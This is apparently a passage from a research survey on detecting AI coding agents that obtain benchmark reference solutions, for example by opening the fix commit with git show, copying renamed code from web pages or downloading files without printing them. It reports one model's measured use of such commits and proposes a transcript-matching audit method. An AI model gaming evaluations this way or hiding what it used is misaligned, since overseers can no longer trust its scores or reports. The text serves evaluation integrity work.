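A narrower rule counts only commands that display the reference solution. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 used `git show` on the exact commit containing the fix in 4.67% of SWE-bench Pro tasks. This rule produces far fewer false positives, since an agent has little innocent reason to open that commit. But after the researchers removed the later commit history, the model's score fell by 6.87 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%. Failing every task where it had opened that commit would still leave about 2 points of the drop unexplained. Some of that could be random variation, but the model may also have found the fix in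 other ways, such as with `git log -p`, which lists commits along with their edits.

### Copies that carry no sign of their origin

All of these audits work best when the copy has a recognisable label, such as the project's name, a GitHub address or a commit hash. Suppose instead that an agent searches the web for code that merges intervals and opens `spans_util.py` in a calendar program. The file contains version B, which is version A with the names changed. The agent reads it and submits version D.

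Wang and colleagues' rules would flag this run if the file came from a known code host, but probably not if it came from a personal website. To a judge model, the run would look like a programmer reading an example in an unrelated project. Ludwig and colleagues give their judges the repository's name, the starting commit and the transcript, but not the reference solution, so the judges have nothing to compare the file with. Mohl and colleagues give their scanners the reference solution where one is available, but the scanner still has to detect the resemblance somewhere in a long transcript.

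A clone detector could do that part. The evaluator would compare the reference solution with everything the agent read, rather than with what it submitted. An agent can't disguise a copy before reading it, so this replaces a difficult Type-4 comparison with an easier one. With its original minimum match length of nine tokens, JPlag finds no similarity between versions A and D, but a complete match between versions A and B.

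No published audit appears to have done this for code, although several have done something close:

- Luo and colleagues compare the output of an agent's Git commands with its submission, to corroborate that the agent used what it read. This doesn't involve the reference solution, and a thorough rewrite would weaken the match.
- Before a run, Wang and colleagues compare the fixed code with every file in the task image. This covers what an agent could read on disk, but not what it downloads.
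- When Wang, Zhang and colleagues audited web searches for medical exam answers, they measured the longest passage that each opened page shared with the exam question.
- Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, trace individual answers. They use the reference answer to find the important values in an agent's output, then check whether each value came from a command's output, from an input or the prompt, or from text the agent typed. They acknowledge that if an agent invents a value and has a script print it, the value looks computed.

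The full method is therefore an inference from these partial versions, and nobody has measured its error rates. An evaluator could carry it out in five steps:

1. Collect everything that entered the transcript from outside, including command output, opened files and web pages, and note when each item arrived.
2. Remove whatever the task supplied, such as the issue and the broken files, which closely resemble the fixed ones.
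3. Remove text that the agent wrote itself. An agent that prints its own finished code would otherwise seem to have read a copy.
4. Look for the lines that the reference solution adds, and measure how much of them each remaining item contains.
5. Give the strongest matches to a person or a judge model, along with the agent's code from before and after it read them.

The last step is to determine whether the agent derived its solution from the copy. If the agent wrote its final solution before it opened the copy, the copy contributed nothing. If it dropped a failing approach right after opening the copy and adopted the copy's approach, that is strong evidence of derivation, even if the two solutions share little text.

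The comparison would take little compute, because the reference solution is short and winnowing needs only one pass through the transcript. False positives would be a greater concern, because each additional file the agent opens could produce a false match. If one unrelated file in 10,000 matches by accident, an agent that opens 300 files has about a 3% chance of at least one false match. An evaluator could set the threshold using transcripts from sealed runs, in which every match is accidental.

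Short fixes such as Django's would still be difficult, and any page that discusses the bug might contain the changed lines. The method would also miss a copy that someone had thoroughly rewritten or translated before the agent found it.

### Missing records and long transcripts

An agent can use a file without displaying it. If it copies a module from an installed package into the project with `cp`, the transcript contains the command but none of the code. A script can also download a file and extract a function from it without printing any of the code. To detect this, the evaluator has to keep the downloaded files and a log of network traffic as well as the transcript.

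Sonthalia and colleagues kept such records for their data-labelling runs and told their judge model to reconstruct any download that was missing from the agent's working folder. But in the one contaminated run the judge found, the agent's final report mentioned the mirror and the training data. The result therefore doesn't show how well the judge would detect an agent that hid what it had used.

Length is a problem even when the record is complete. Mohl and colleagues note that some evaluations use between 100 million and a billion tokens per task, which nobody could read in full. A judge model may have to read a long transcript in parts, and the CodeArts team warns that cutting it at fixed intervals can separate a command from its result. It can also separate the message where an agent reads a fix from the one where it uses it, which were 17 messages apart in the Django example.

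### Judging influence

When the record is complete and somebody has found the relevant passage, auditors still have to decide how much influence counts. The four groups that audited transcripts for copied solutions or labels set different standards:

| Audit | What the agent must have done |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Viewed the reference or something derived from it |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Obtained or recalled hidden information that plausibly helped |
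| Luo and colleagues | Knowingly used a shortcut that affected the grade, or was meant to |
| Sonthalia and colleagues | Used the leaked labels, or a model trained on them, to produce its final answers |

The same run can therefore count as a violation in one audit and not in another. If an agent opens the fix, sees that it matches its plan and carries on, Wang and colleagues would count the run as retrieval. Ludwig and colleagues' judges would have to decide whether the confirmation had helped. Sonthalia and colleagues' judge can answer "needs review" when it is unclear whether the agent used what it found, although none of their runs received that verdict.

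People apply even the same standard differently. When Luo and colleagues' two annotators disagreed, the same one was always stricter. Reading the transcript more carefully may not settle such cases, because the transcript can't show what the agent would have written without the copy. Rerunning the task with the agent sealed off from the copy can give some idea of that.
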